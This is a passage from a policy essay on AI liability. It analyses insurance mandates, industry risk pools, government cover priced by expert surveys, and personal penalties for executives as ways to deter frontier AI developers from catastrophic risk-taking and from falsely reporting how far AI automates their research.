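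Studies that Trout cites suggest that pollution insurance sometimes makes firms less careful about frequent, minor pollution, but insurance against rare and serious events, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have made them more careful. Insurers have coped fairly well with catastrophe risks they knew about but could not measure precisely. They did badly with the September 11 attacks and the lengthy Covid lockdowns, which they had not considered, though governments and markets did not foresee those losses either.

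### What cover a developer can buy

The AI insurance on sale in late 2026 would cover only a tiny fraction of the losses from a catastrophe. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, which mostly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle one copyright lawsuit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

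Ordinary business policies may cover some AI losses because they don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered in this "silent" way. Some of this cover may now disappear. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others, including one for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use the existing exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has warned insurers that excluding AI will lead to more disputes, and says it will recommend that clients look elsewhere for cover.

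In its registration statement, quoted in the National Law Review, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to get some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, but the figures support this warning. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. All US property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1,100 billion, less than a quarter of the cost of a $5,000 billion disaster.

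Small policies can still produce information. Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, which amounts to a limited audit, and a policy shows investors and regulators that an outsider was willing to risk money on the result. But an insurer with $50 million at stake can't afford to investigate a frontier developer in much depth.

### A narrow mandate with high limits

Trout would require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need cover of about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for events such as failures of critical infrastructure. He contrasts this with a mandate for many AI companies to buy about $100 million of general cover. He expects such policies would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it, and that insurers would wait for losses to occur before working out what to charge.

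He would also bar developers from using captives, insurers that a company owns and uses to insure itself. Large technology companies already have them. A captive does little to restrain its owner, and the money for claims ultimately comes from the same company.

Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6% to 10% of the insured sum each year. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, but he expects that the market would not provide cover above about $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers don't. The joint scheme would cost developers more, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

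The premium would hardly affect a rich developer's decisions. Anthropic has enough cash to pay a $2 billion claim more than a hundred times. In the running example, $2 billion of cover from an insurer that observed care perfectly would raise the developer's spending on care from $1 billion to about $1.01 billion, and $20 billion of cover would raise it to about $1.1 billion. Trout was surprised to conclude that insurers could help more with other problems than with judgment-proofness, and developers were much poorer when he wrote.

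The case for his mandate therefore rests mainly on the insurer's inspections and research. A government could hire inspectors directly, but most of the expertise is in the industry, and a mutual could borrow engineers from its members. The members would also lose money if the mutual overlooked a risk at one of them.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell careful AI developers from careless ones, because the technology changes so fast. Trout accepts that this is hard, but replies that insurers can insist on specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. He adds that even a crude premium based on a company's size makes it more expensive to deploy AI widely. But such a premium would deter careful expansion as much as careless expansion. Trout also takes seriously the concern that private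 inspectors would leave the government with too little expertise of its own, though he thinks public and private oversight can reinforce each other.

### How nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring an industry against accidents that could bankrupt any one company. In the 1950s, utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not provide enough of it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now provides two layers of cover for harm to the public.

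For the first layer, operators must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to the second layer, whoever caused the accident. An operator can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if claims and legal costs require it, payable at no more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers together provide a little over $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether victims received more.

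The second layer costs operators almost nothing unless an accident happens, and it doesn't depend on the company at fault surviving. An AI version would have far fewer contributors. Raising $15 billion from five frontier developers would require $3 billion from each, which a company like Anthropic could easily pay.

Copying the limit on liability would be dangerous. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, many times what the American scheme could pay. Developers could also have less to lose under such a limit than they do now. If the developer in the running example could never owe more than $16 billion, it would spend nothing on care, and the chance of disaster would double from 1% to 2%. Trout argues that a high enough limit would do little harm, because firms stop improving safety once the possible loss is very large. That may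 be true, but $16 billion is not a very large loss for companies worth more than $1 trillion.

Trout credits insurers with helping to cut serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants by more than a factor of ten. He also reports that they judged the risk better than the government did. In the 1970s, insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the estimate in the latest official study at the time was one per 20,000 years.

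After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators also set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants. But the federal regulator stations its own inspectors at every plant, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to insurance. Frontier AI has no comparable public inspectors for an insurer to supplement.

### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

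Developers could also share liability up to the full value of their assets. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the others should cover the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. State funds in the US use a similar arrangement to have surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer's customers.

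Suppose five developers each have $200 billion. Together they could pay $1,000 billion, a fifth of the cost of the $5,000 billion disaster. A developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $200 billion, so each developer acting alone would still spend $1 billion on care. But the disaster would now ruin the other four as well, so if all five could agree on a level of care and verify that everyone kept to it, each would spend about $3.5 billion. This would reduce each developer's chance of causing a disaster from 1% to about 0.45%.

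Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour. They might form a mutual insurer with several tiers of cover, offering the higher tiers only to companies that took extra precautions. Rivals should be good at monitoring one another, because they understand the technology and often hire each other's researchers.

Industry pools might also expose false reports. Suppose four developers together owe $400 billion, and the pool's formula divides the bill in proportion to the share of each developer's research that AI leads. If the true share is 40% at all four but one reports 15%, its bill falls from $100 billion to about $44 billion. The other three pay the difference, so they have a strong reason to challenge the figure. But the formula would also give each developer a new reason to lie, so it would be safer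 to use measures that are easier to check, such as revenue.

An agreement on care would probably fail without verification. A developer that promised to spend $3.5 billion but secretly spent $1 billion would be about $1.4 billion better off on average, while its rivals bore most of the added risk. A developer could also free-ride by paying out its cash or borrowing against its assets, leaving the richest companies to pay more of the bill. Foreign developers outside the scheme would pay nothing.

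Developers might also cooperate too closely. Companies that meet regularly to discuss safety and release dates could use those meetings to fix prices or keep out new competitors. Friedman thinks US antitrust law would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Congress could limit the exemption to safety and require a regulator to attend the meetings. Even so, a developer that learned a rival had understated its automation might help hide it by settling the matter privately, since a public scandal could lead to a pause for all of them.

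Another objection is that developers will take less care if others share the bill. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after the developer at fault had run out of money. The developer would keep its existing incentive to take care, though that incentive is already too weak. He also warns that waiting for bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important advance in safety, or pass its assets to a less scrupulous owner. A law could instead set a fixed sum above which the others would contribute, and treat their payments as a loan for the developer to repay.

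Careful companies may reasonably complain about paying for a careless rival, but Friedman's formula would charge less risky companies less. Without the scheme, the loss would fall on the victims, who have even less influence over the careless developer than its rivals do. However, the scheme depends on courts holding developers liable. If courts rarely do, companies are unlikely to have to pay for a rival's harm and have little reason to watch each other.

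### Government cover with fees set by expert surveys

Five developers with $200 billion each could together pay for only a fifth of a $5,000 billion disaster. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover such risks and charge developers in advance. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. The government could collect the fee while the developer was still solvent. A fair fee would be $10 billion if the chance of a $5,000 billion disaster was 0.2%, and $50 billion if it was 1%.

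A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely it was. The survey would include the developers' own experts, who know the most but have a reason to play down the risk. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If a fraction *a* of respondents gives an answer, and their average prediction for it was *m* (a geometric average), each person who gave it scores

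log(*a* / *m*)

Suppose 30% of respondents say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, and the group predicted that 20% would say so. Those who gave this answer receive a positive score. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who hold an opinion therefore tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly, as long as enough of the others do too.

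But a developer can also save on its fee by lying. Suppose 100 respondents have equal weight and all believe the chance of disaster is 1%. If one developer's expert answers zero, the average falls to 0.99% and the developer saves $500 million. The reward for honesty would have to be worth more than $500 million to outweigh this saving.

Trout suggests either making the rewards very large or ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee. Under the second option, a developer might exaggerate the risk, since that would raise its rivals' fees but not its own. Developers could all save money by agreeing to give low estimates. To prevent this, Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ensure that the great majority of respondents were independent experts.

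He criticises the fees that the US government used to charge nuclear operators for similar cover. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it. His own scheme could have the same weakness, because he recommends basing the fee on computing power. A developer that doubled its spending on safety would pay the same fee until the next survey, and its rivals would share any later reduction. Since the government would pay the damages, the developer would have little financial reason to spend more on safety.

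Asking experts about each developer separately would help. Independent experts would need to know much more about the companies to answer well, but Trout points out that the developers' own experts could give a risk estimate without revealing the secrets behind it.

The experts could also be wrong, since nobody can check their estimates against catastrophes that have never happened. If they put the chance at 1% when it is really 0.1%, the developer pays $45 billion too much. Trout replies that courts would face the same uncertainty under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, and would probably make less use of the experts' knowledge. He concedes that the survey method needs more testing.

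The government couldn't pay for the very worst disasters either. The fees would then work as a tax on risk, and Trout proposes spending the money on safety research that developers help choose through quadratic financing. Under this method, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. This directs public money to research that several companies find useful but none would fund alone.

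A regulator that offers no insurance could still use a similar survey to decide which reports to audit. It could ask independent experts and researchers at rival companies what share of each developer's research is led by AI. If they estimated about 40% for a developer that had reported 15%, the gap wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, but it would give the regulator a reason to audit that developer first.

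## Personal liability of executives

Fines, bonds and insurance premiums all come out of a company's money, but people decide what the company reports. Executives who sign a false report usually get only a small part of what the company gains from it, so a punishment far too small to deter the company may deter them. The state can also imprison them or ban them from their jobs, even if they have no money to pay a fine.

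### A small share of a large gain

Suppose an executive owns 1% of a developer that would gain $3 billion by lying about how far it has automated its research. His share of the gain is $30 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, deterring the company takes a $30 billion fine, but the executive would be deterred by a punishment he considers as bad as losing $300 million.

If an executive owns 1% of a company worth $1.2 trillion, his shares are worth $12 billion, so he could pay a $300 million fine. A court can seize those shares, whose price reflects the company's expected profits, even though it can't seize the expected profits themselves. The fine would have to be much larger than usual, though. In 2018 Elon Musk paid $20 million, roughly 0.1% of his wealth, to settle a claim by the Securities and Exchange Commission that he had misled investors about taking Tesla private.

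Prison and bans matter more for people who own little. If a compliance officer would earn an extra $2 million when the company avoids a pause, and has a one-in-ten chance of being punished for misreporting, deterring him takes a loss of $20 million, which may be more than he has. A ten-year ban from working for frontier developers would be enough if it cut his pay by $2 million a year. A prison sentence might be enough even if he had no savings.

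These figures assume that the state is as likely to punish the executive as the company. But a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the executive personally knew the report was false. If that lowers the chance of punishment from 10% to 2%, the punishment must feel like a loss of $1.5 billion to deter the executive with the 1% stake. The figures also leave out motives other than money. An executive who believes that a pause would give the lead to a more reckless rival may think it his duty to lie.

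### When punishing people adds to fining the company

*The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) shows that it makes no difference whether the state fines a company or its employee if the company can observe what the employee does and adjust his pay accordingly. A company that faces the fine passes it on to the employee through his pay. An employee who faces the fine himself demands higher pay for any risk the company wants him to take. In that case the state might as well fine the company, which is usually cheaper.

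A developer cannot pass a fine on to the responsible executive through lower pay when the offence comes to light years later, when contracts fix pay in advance, or when the fine is much larger than anyone's salary. A $15 billion fine, for example, would far exceed what a developer could recover from its head of policy.

In an example from *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993), taking care would cost an employee $2,000 and cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. If an accident happens, his employer can at most withhold his pay of about $32,000. Care lowers his chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth only about $1,000 to him, so he is careless. If the state can also fine him $100,000 for an accident, care is worth about $4,000 to him, so he takes it. The state can collect more than the employer because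 it can threaten to jail him if he doesn't pay.

The employer in this example welcomes the fine on its employee because it pays for every accident and wants fewer of them. A developer's shareholders may not welcome a fine on an employee whose false report averts a pause. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, study crimes of this kind, which benefit the company and which employees commit only because the company rewards them.

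Such a company can try to offset the threat of punishment by paying the executive more. Suppose the executive with the 1% stake faces a 10% chance of a sentence that feels like a loss of $500 million. The threat is equivalent to an expected loss of $50 million, while his share of the gain is $30 million. A bonus of a little over $20 million, which is less than 1% of the company's gain, would make misreporting worthwhile for him. A personal penalty equivalent to a few hundred million dollars therefore deters him only if the company doesn't compensate him for the risk.

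A company can't put in writing a deal to pay an executive for misreporting risk, and anyone who approves the deal risks prosecution too. If five people have to know about the lie and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one will. But Mullin and Snyder assume that the government cannot tell from a pay package whether it rewards a crime, and a board could easily disguise a $20 million payment as an ordinary bonus.

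A company with no assets is less able to compensate an employee for the risk of personal punishment. Suppose a contractor would gain $3 million from a false report but has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. It can pay the employee who signs the report only if it isn't caught, so it can offer him at most $1.8 million on average. If he would want $1 million to overcome his conscience, he signs. If getting caught would also bring him a punishment that feels like losing $4 million, he would want $2.6 million, which the contractor cannot offer. A larger fine on the contractor would not have stopped him from signing, because the contractor already loses everything if caught.

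Corporate penalties are still needed alongside personal ones. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that employees often can't pay, that prison is expensive, and that a company can often identify the culprit more cheaply than the state can. However, a company that pays the same fine whether or not it monitors its staff and reports offences may prefer not to investigate, because it could uncover evidence against itself. They therefore favour a high fine that is reduced, but still substantial, for companies that do both.

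### How severe a sentence must be

Segerson and Tietenberg also consider prison for people who fall below a required standard of conduct. If B is what a person gains by doing so and p is the chance of punishment, the sentence J must satisfy

J ≥ B / (p × (1 + r))

J is the loss of money that would feel as bad as the sentence, and r is the added damage to the person's reputation, as a fraction of J. If the gain from lying is $30 million, the chance of punishment is 10% and r is 0.5, deterrence requires a punishment that feels like a loss of $300 million, with $200 million from the sentence and $100 million from the damage to reputation. As with a fine for misreporting, the formula leaves out the harm that the lie conceals.

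Prison costs the public money and takes people out of work, so economists since Becker have preferred fines. But if the threat of prison deters executives from misreporting, the state never has to imprison them. Polinsky and Shavell recommend punishing employees only when they fall short of a standard, even if the company pays for every accident. A duty to report truthfully is a standard of this kind.

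### Signed certificates and lies to an agency

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. Section 906 requires them to sign a separate certificate for the financial statements. Knowingly signing a false certificate carries up to ten years in prison, and willfully signing one carries up to twenty.

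In June 2002 the SEC ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by August 14, which let researchers test whether investors value such signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movement in share prices, whether or not a company certified. Investors had apparently already worked out which accounts to distrust. Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies under the order, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to judge, and found that their shares gained about 0.3% to 0.6% around certification. An AI laboratory is at least as hard to judge as a bank, so investors might value a signature more there. Both studies measured investors' beliefs, however, so they don't show whether certification made executives more honest.

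Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required executives to certify their companies' financial reports, managers flattered profits less through accounting estimates and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The act changed much else at the same time, so certification may not be the cause. Still, a developer whose executives had to certify an automation figure might likewise reorganise its research to keep the figure low, for example by having a person nominally lead each project.

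Anthropic's executives have had to sign certificates under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act since the company listed its shares. These would cover an automation figure in its annual report, but not one it sends to a regulator in confidence. OpenAI is still private, so its executives do not sign such certificates.

Individuals who lie to a US federal agency can go to prison even if they never signed a certificate. Section 1001 of title 18, the statute on false statements to the government, carries a sentence of up to five years. Prosecutors can also charge more specific offences. Oliver Schmidt, who ran Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, misled regulators about software that cheated emissions tests. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison and fined him $400,000. Prosecutors also charged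 Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

### Executives who should have known

A legislature can remove the need to prove knowledge by punishing whoever had the power to prevent the offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because rats had got into a warehouse in Baltimore. Although he had delegated sanitation to others, the Court held that he was guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. His fine was $250. Later courts have imposed harsher sentences. Two egg producers each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although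 prosecutors did not show that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs and other matters of public health. It could do much to deter misreporting, because prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive knew a report was false. Suppose auditors examine every report, discover 60% of false ones and can prove knowledge in a fifth of those cases. To deter an executive who would gain $30 million from a false report, the punishment must then seem to him as bad as losing $250 million. If knowledge need not be proved, the sum falls to $50 million. But some honest executives would also be punished. If an honest executive has a 5% chance of the same punishment, the sum needed for deterrence rises to about $55 million, and he loses an average of $2.7 million per report. That risk to honest executives may be tolerable if the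 punishment is a fine, but hardly if it is prison.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of his responsibilities. Regulators can fine a manager or ban him from the industry if the bank breaks a rule in his area and they prove that he didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original legislation put the burden of proof on managers, but Parliament changed this in May 2016.

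The best-known case under the regime concerns a misleading letter that Barclays sent to the Financial Conduct Authority in 2019. Barclays wrote that its chief executive, Jes Staley, had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Staley approved the letter. The regulator found that he had acted recklessly, fined him £1.8 million and banned him from senior posts in finance. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but cut the fine to £1.1 million. The regulator did not need a criminal conviction, and the ban ended a career that had paid Staley far more than the fine.

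In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved, though they were answering their own regulator.

Two American studies compare managers with different levels of personal liability. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated in Nevada, which shields directors and officers from most lawsuits, were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish financial results that they later had to correct. Companies choose where to incorporate, so the law may attract dishonest managers rather than encourage dishonesty. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, avoid much of this problem by studying nineteenth-century New England bankers. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only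 for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability seems to affect how managers run a company, though neither study tests the threat of prison.

### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Executives are easier to punish if their company pays them late. Suppose a law requires the executive with the 1% stake to leave $300 million of his shares with a trustee for five years, and to forfeit them if a court finds that the developer knowingly misreported while he was responsible for its reports. At a 10% chance of detection, his expected loss is $30 million, which offsets his gain. The arrangement resembles a bond but costs him little, because he would probably have kept most of his shares anyway. He also can't hide the shares or sell them before the auditors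 finish.

The shares may be worth much less once the lie comes out. If exposure cuts the company's value from $1,200 billion to $500 billion, as in an earlier example, he would have to leave shares worth $720 million before exposure to be sure of losing $300 million. That is still only 6% of his $12 billion holding.

The Staley case suggests how much losing deferred pay can add to a fine. Barclays withheld £17.8 million in bonuses and shares from him, about sixteen times the fine that the tribunal left in place. British regulators nevertheless shortened the deferral period for senior bankers in 2025, partly to help London compete for staff.

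Clawbacks recover money that the company has already paid. Since 2023, listed US companies that correct their accounts have had to recover excess incentive pay from the previous three years, even if the executives who received it did nothing wrong. The rules also forbid companies to reimburse executives for the pay they return. But these clawbacks apply only to pay based on financial results or the share price. A false automation figure that left the accounts correct would not trigger them.

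Many companies adopted clawbacks before the law required it. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen and others (2012) found that these companies had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. The same researchers later found that managers turned instead to cutting spending on research and other items, as they had after Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies that volunteer for a clawback may also be improving their controls in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the clawback caused.

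### Indemnification and directors' insurance

A personal fine does not deter an executive if his company pays it. Mullin and Snyder report that most US states let companies indemnify their executives, which means reimbursing their legal costs, settlements and fines. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays these costs if the company can't or won't. In a 2002 survey they cite, 98% of US companies with more than 500 shareholders had this insurance.

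The usual exception is for willful crimes, but it may have little effect in practice. Mullin and Snyder summarise the law professor Christopher Stone's argument that many offences require little proof of intent, that a conviction doesn't by itself establish bad faith, and that the company's lawyer often handles the payment without telling the authorities. Most civil cases settle without an admission of guilt, so the exception doesn't apply to them. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public US companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Executives are more exposed than outside directors, but the same insurance covers them.

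The SEC has responded by making some defendants who settle promise not to seek reimbursement. A law on AI reporting could similarly forbid developers from paying their executives' fines. Nobody else can serve an executive's prison sentence or ban, but the company could still pay the executive extra in advance for the risk.

Economists see some reasons to allow indemnification. Honest executives want protection because courts make mistakes, and a company can bear this risk more easily than a person can. In Mullin and Snyder's model, prohibiting indemnification hurts honest companies more than criminal ones. Polinsky and Shavell would also let employees insure against liability, provided that the company and the employee together pay for the whole harm. A frontier developer could not meet this condition for a catastrophe.

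Mullin and Snyder find one good reason to prohibit companies from paying their executives' fines, which is that an executive who must pay his own fine has a reason to testify against the company in return for a lower one. Suppose that auditors examine every report and discover 60% of false ones, and that an executive's testimony raises the chance of proof from 20% to 60%. The chance of conviction then rises from 12% to 36%, and the fine needed to deter the company from a lie that would gain it $3 billion falls from $25 billion to about $8 billion. Even if the prosecutor halves the executive's fine from $300 million to $150 million, his expected loss rises from $36 million to $54 million, because conviction is more likely. This may be the strongest argument for personal liability when a regulator's main difficulty is proving that a false report was made knowingly.

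### Proving what an executive knew

The people who know most about a false report often gain less from it than others do. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about software on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, but no senior executives. Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

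Executives can also avoid conviction by blaming their staff. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud and testified that he had directed it. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

An executive can also arrange not to learn the facts. US courts treat this as knowledge if he believed something was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, but usually not if he merely failed to ask. The section 302 certificate partly addresses this by requiring him to state that he has set up controls to keep himself informed. If he hasn't, the statement is false regardless of what he knew about the figures. Many companies therefore have junior managers sign certificates for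 their own departments, which gives the executive better information but also lets him shift blame to those managers.

Claude models assigned the levels of AI research automation behind Anthropic's published 26% figure. If AI systems also compile the reports to a regulator, a figure may be badly wrong without any person knowing. A law could require a named executive to have people check a random sample of the classifications by hand and to certify the results. The executive would then either know about large errors or have broken a simple rule, and auditors could easily check whether it was followed.

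### Recruitment and cautious reports

After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies had to pay more for directors but could still find them. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) report that premiums for directors' insurance doubled and directors' pay rose, especially at smaller companies, but boards grew larger. This is evidence against the common objection that good managers will refuse jobs that could send them to prison.

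Frontier developers could easily afford to compensate executives for the risk of mistaken punishment. If an honest executive has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being wrongly punished, and the punishment would be as bad for him as losing $300 million, he needs about $300,000 a year in extra pay, or somewhat more if he dislikes risk. Extra pay works less well for a safety researcher who has to sign for figures he can't control. The law should place the duty to sign on someone with authority over both the research and the report, or it will drive away the staff the public most needs in these companies.

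Another objection is that executives who fear liability will sign only reports full of caveats. A regulator can limit this by requiring reports to state the risk as a number on a defined scale and explain the method behind it. Caveats are then harmless, and may help an auditor decide where to look. An executive who refuses to sign, or who resigns just before a report is due, also gives the regulator useful information.

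Personal penalties can make reporting less accurate if they depend on how high the reported figure is. In 2004 China gave each province ceilings for accidental deaths and held back the promotion of officials who exceeded them. Fisman and Wang (2017) found that reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings and dropped sharply above them, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers. A law that punished executives for automating too much of their research would likewise encourage them to underreport it. The law should penalize executives for reporting a false figure, whether the true one is high or low.

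### The perjury clause in California's SB 1047

An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have made AI executives personally answerable for their companies' safety reports. It required developers of the largest models to certify each year that they were complying with the bill. According to the text on LegiPlex, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, which carries two to four years in prison in California.

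Opponents of California's AI safety bill said that its perjury clause could jail developers for honest mistakes. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the meaning of perjury among the points they misrepresented. California's perjury law applies only to people who state something they know to be false, so an engineer who failed to foresee a danger would not have committed perjury. But executives' worry had some basis, because they would also have had to predict how a court would judge a statement about risks nobody could measure well.

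Amendments removed the clause from California's SB 1047 on August 15, 2024, after comments from the industry, most notably Anthropic, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports. Wiener's office said that a civil penalty was enough to deter lying to the government. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the certificates became "statements of compliance" to the attorney general and that the bill created no new criminal liability. The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. On that description, a company that lied without causing either might have paid no penalty.

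The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September despite the concession. His main complaint was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

### Named individuals in laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI fine large developers for false statements, but not the people who write or approve them. General criminal law may cover some of these people. In New York, knowingly filing a false document with a state office, with intent to defraud the state, is a felony punishable by up to four years in prison. Prosecutors could try to charge an executive under this law for sending the state a false summary, but they would have to prove intent to defraud.

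The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, requires personal certifications in its provisions on audits and independent verification, but only from people outside the developer. The lead auditor must certify the results of the yearly audit. The partner in charge at the verification organisation must certify that its report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organisation is qualified and free of conflicts of interest. These people can vouch only for what the developer shows them. A certificate from the developer's chief executive that the auditors had seen every relevant record would put the risk of liability on the person best placed to hide something.

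The same audit must assess whether the developer has given named senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out its safety framework. This would help a prosecutor show who was in charge, much as the written statements do in British banks, but it creates no personal penalty.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* Act, comes closer to requiring reports on automation. Every three months, listed companies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. For a listed AI developer, these figures could roughly indicate how much research its models had taken over. The company would again pay the penalty, up to $1 million per violation.

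The GUARD Act, another part of Blackburn's bill, contains criminal prohibitions. In the version that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced separately in 2025, these applied to any person who knowingly or recklessly offered chatbots that drew children into sexual conduct or encouraged suicide. The maximum penalty was a $100,000 fine, with no prison term. An executive could therefore have faced a criminal charge over what a chatbot told a child, but the offence did not cover false reports to a regulator about a model's risks.

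## Suspending models and regulating directly

A dangerous model can stay in use even after the company pays a fine or an executive goes to prison. A regulator could instead order the developer to stop selling the model, training it or using it for research. The developer needs no money to obey such an order, so the order can work even if the developer has spent its cash by the time the auditors finish.

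Borrowing against its assets can shield a developer from a fine, because secured lenders are paid first, but it doesn't prevent a suspension. US bankruptcy law stops most creditors from pursuing a bankrupt company, but a government can still enforce safety rules against it. A lender whose collateral includes the model also has a reason to check that the developer is honest, because a suspended model is worth little.

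A suspension also reduces the danger directly, because a contractor's research agents can't cause an accident while they are switched off. This holds even if the contractor has no assets and a fine can't deter it. However, a suspension raises no money for victims, and it can't recall a model that the developer has already published for anyone to download.

### Ninety days without sales

A developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about $178 million a day, so halting all its sales for 90 days would cost it about $16 billion in revenue. Fines of $1 million a day over the same period would total $90 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the fines can deter a lie worth up to $18 million, while the halt can deter one worth up to about $3.2 billion, which is just enough to deter the $3 billion lie in the earlier examples.

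A developer that must pay for most of its computing whether or not it uses it would save little during a suspension, so it would lose almost as much profit as revenue. Some customers might also never return. The larger the company, the more it would lose. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. At that rate, a 90-day suspension would eliminate about $20 billion in revenue.

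Suspending a model may prevent a $5 trillion disaster, but it can't make the owners bear the full cost of one, because they still can't lose more than the company is worth.

Suspension is also a wasteful punishment. A fine moves money from the developer to the public, whereas the sales lost during a suspension benefit only the developer's rivals, and customers lose the use of the model.

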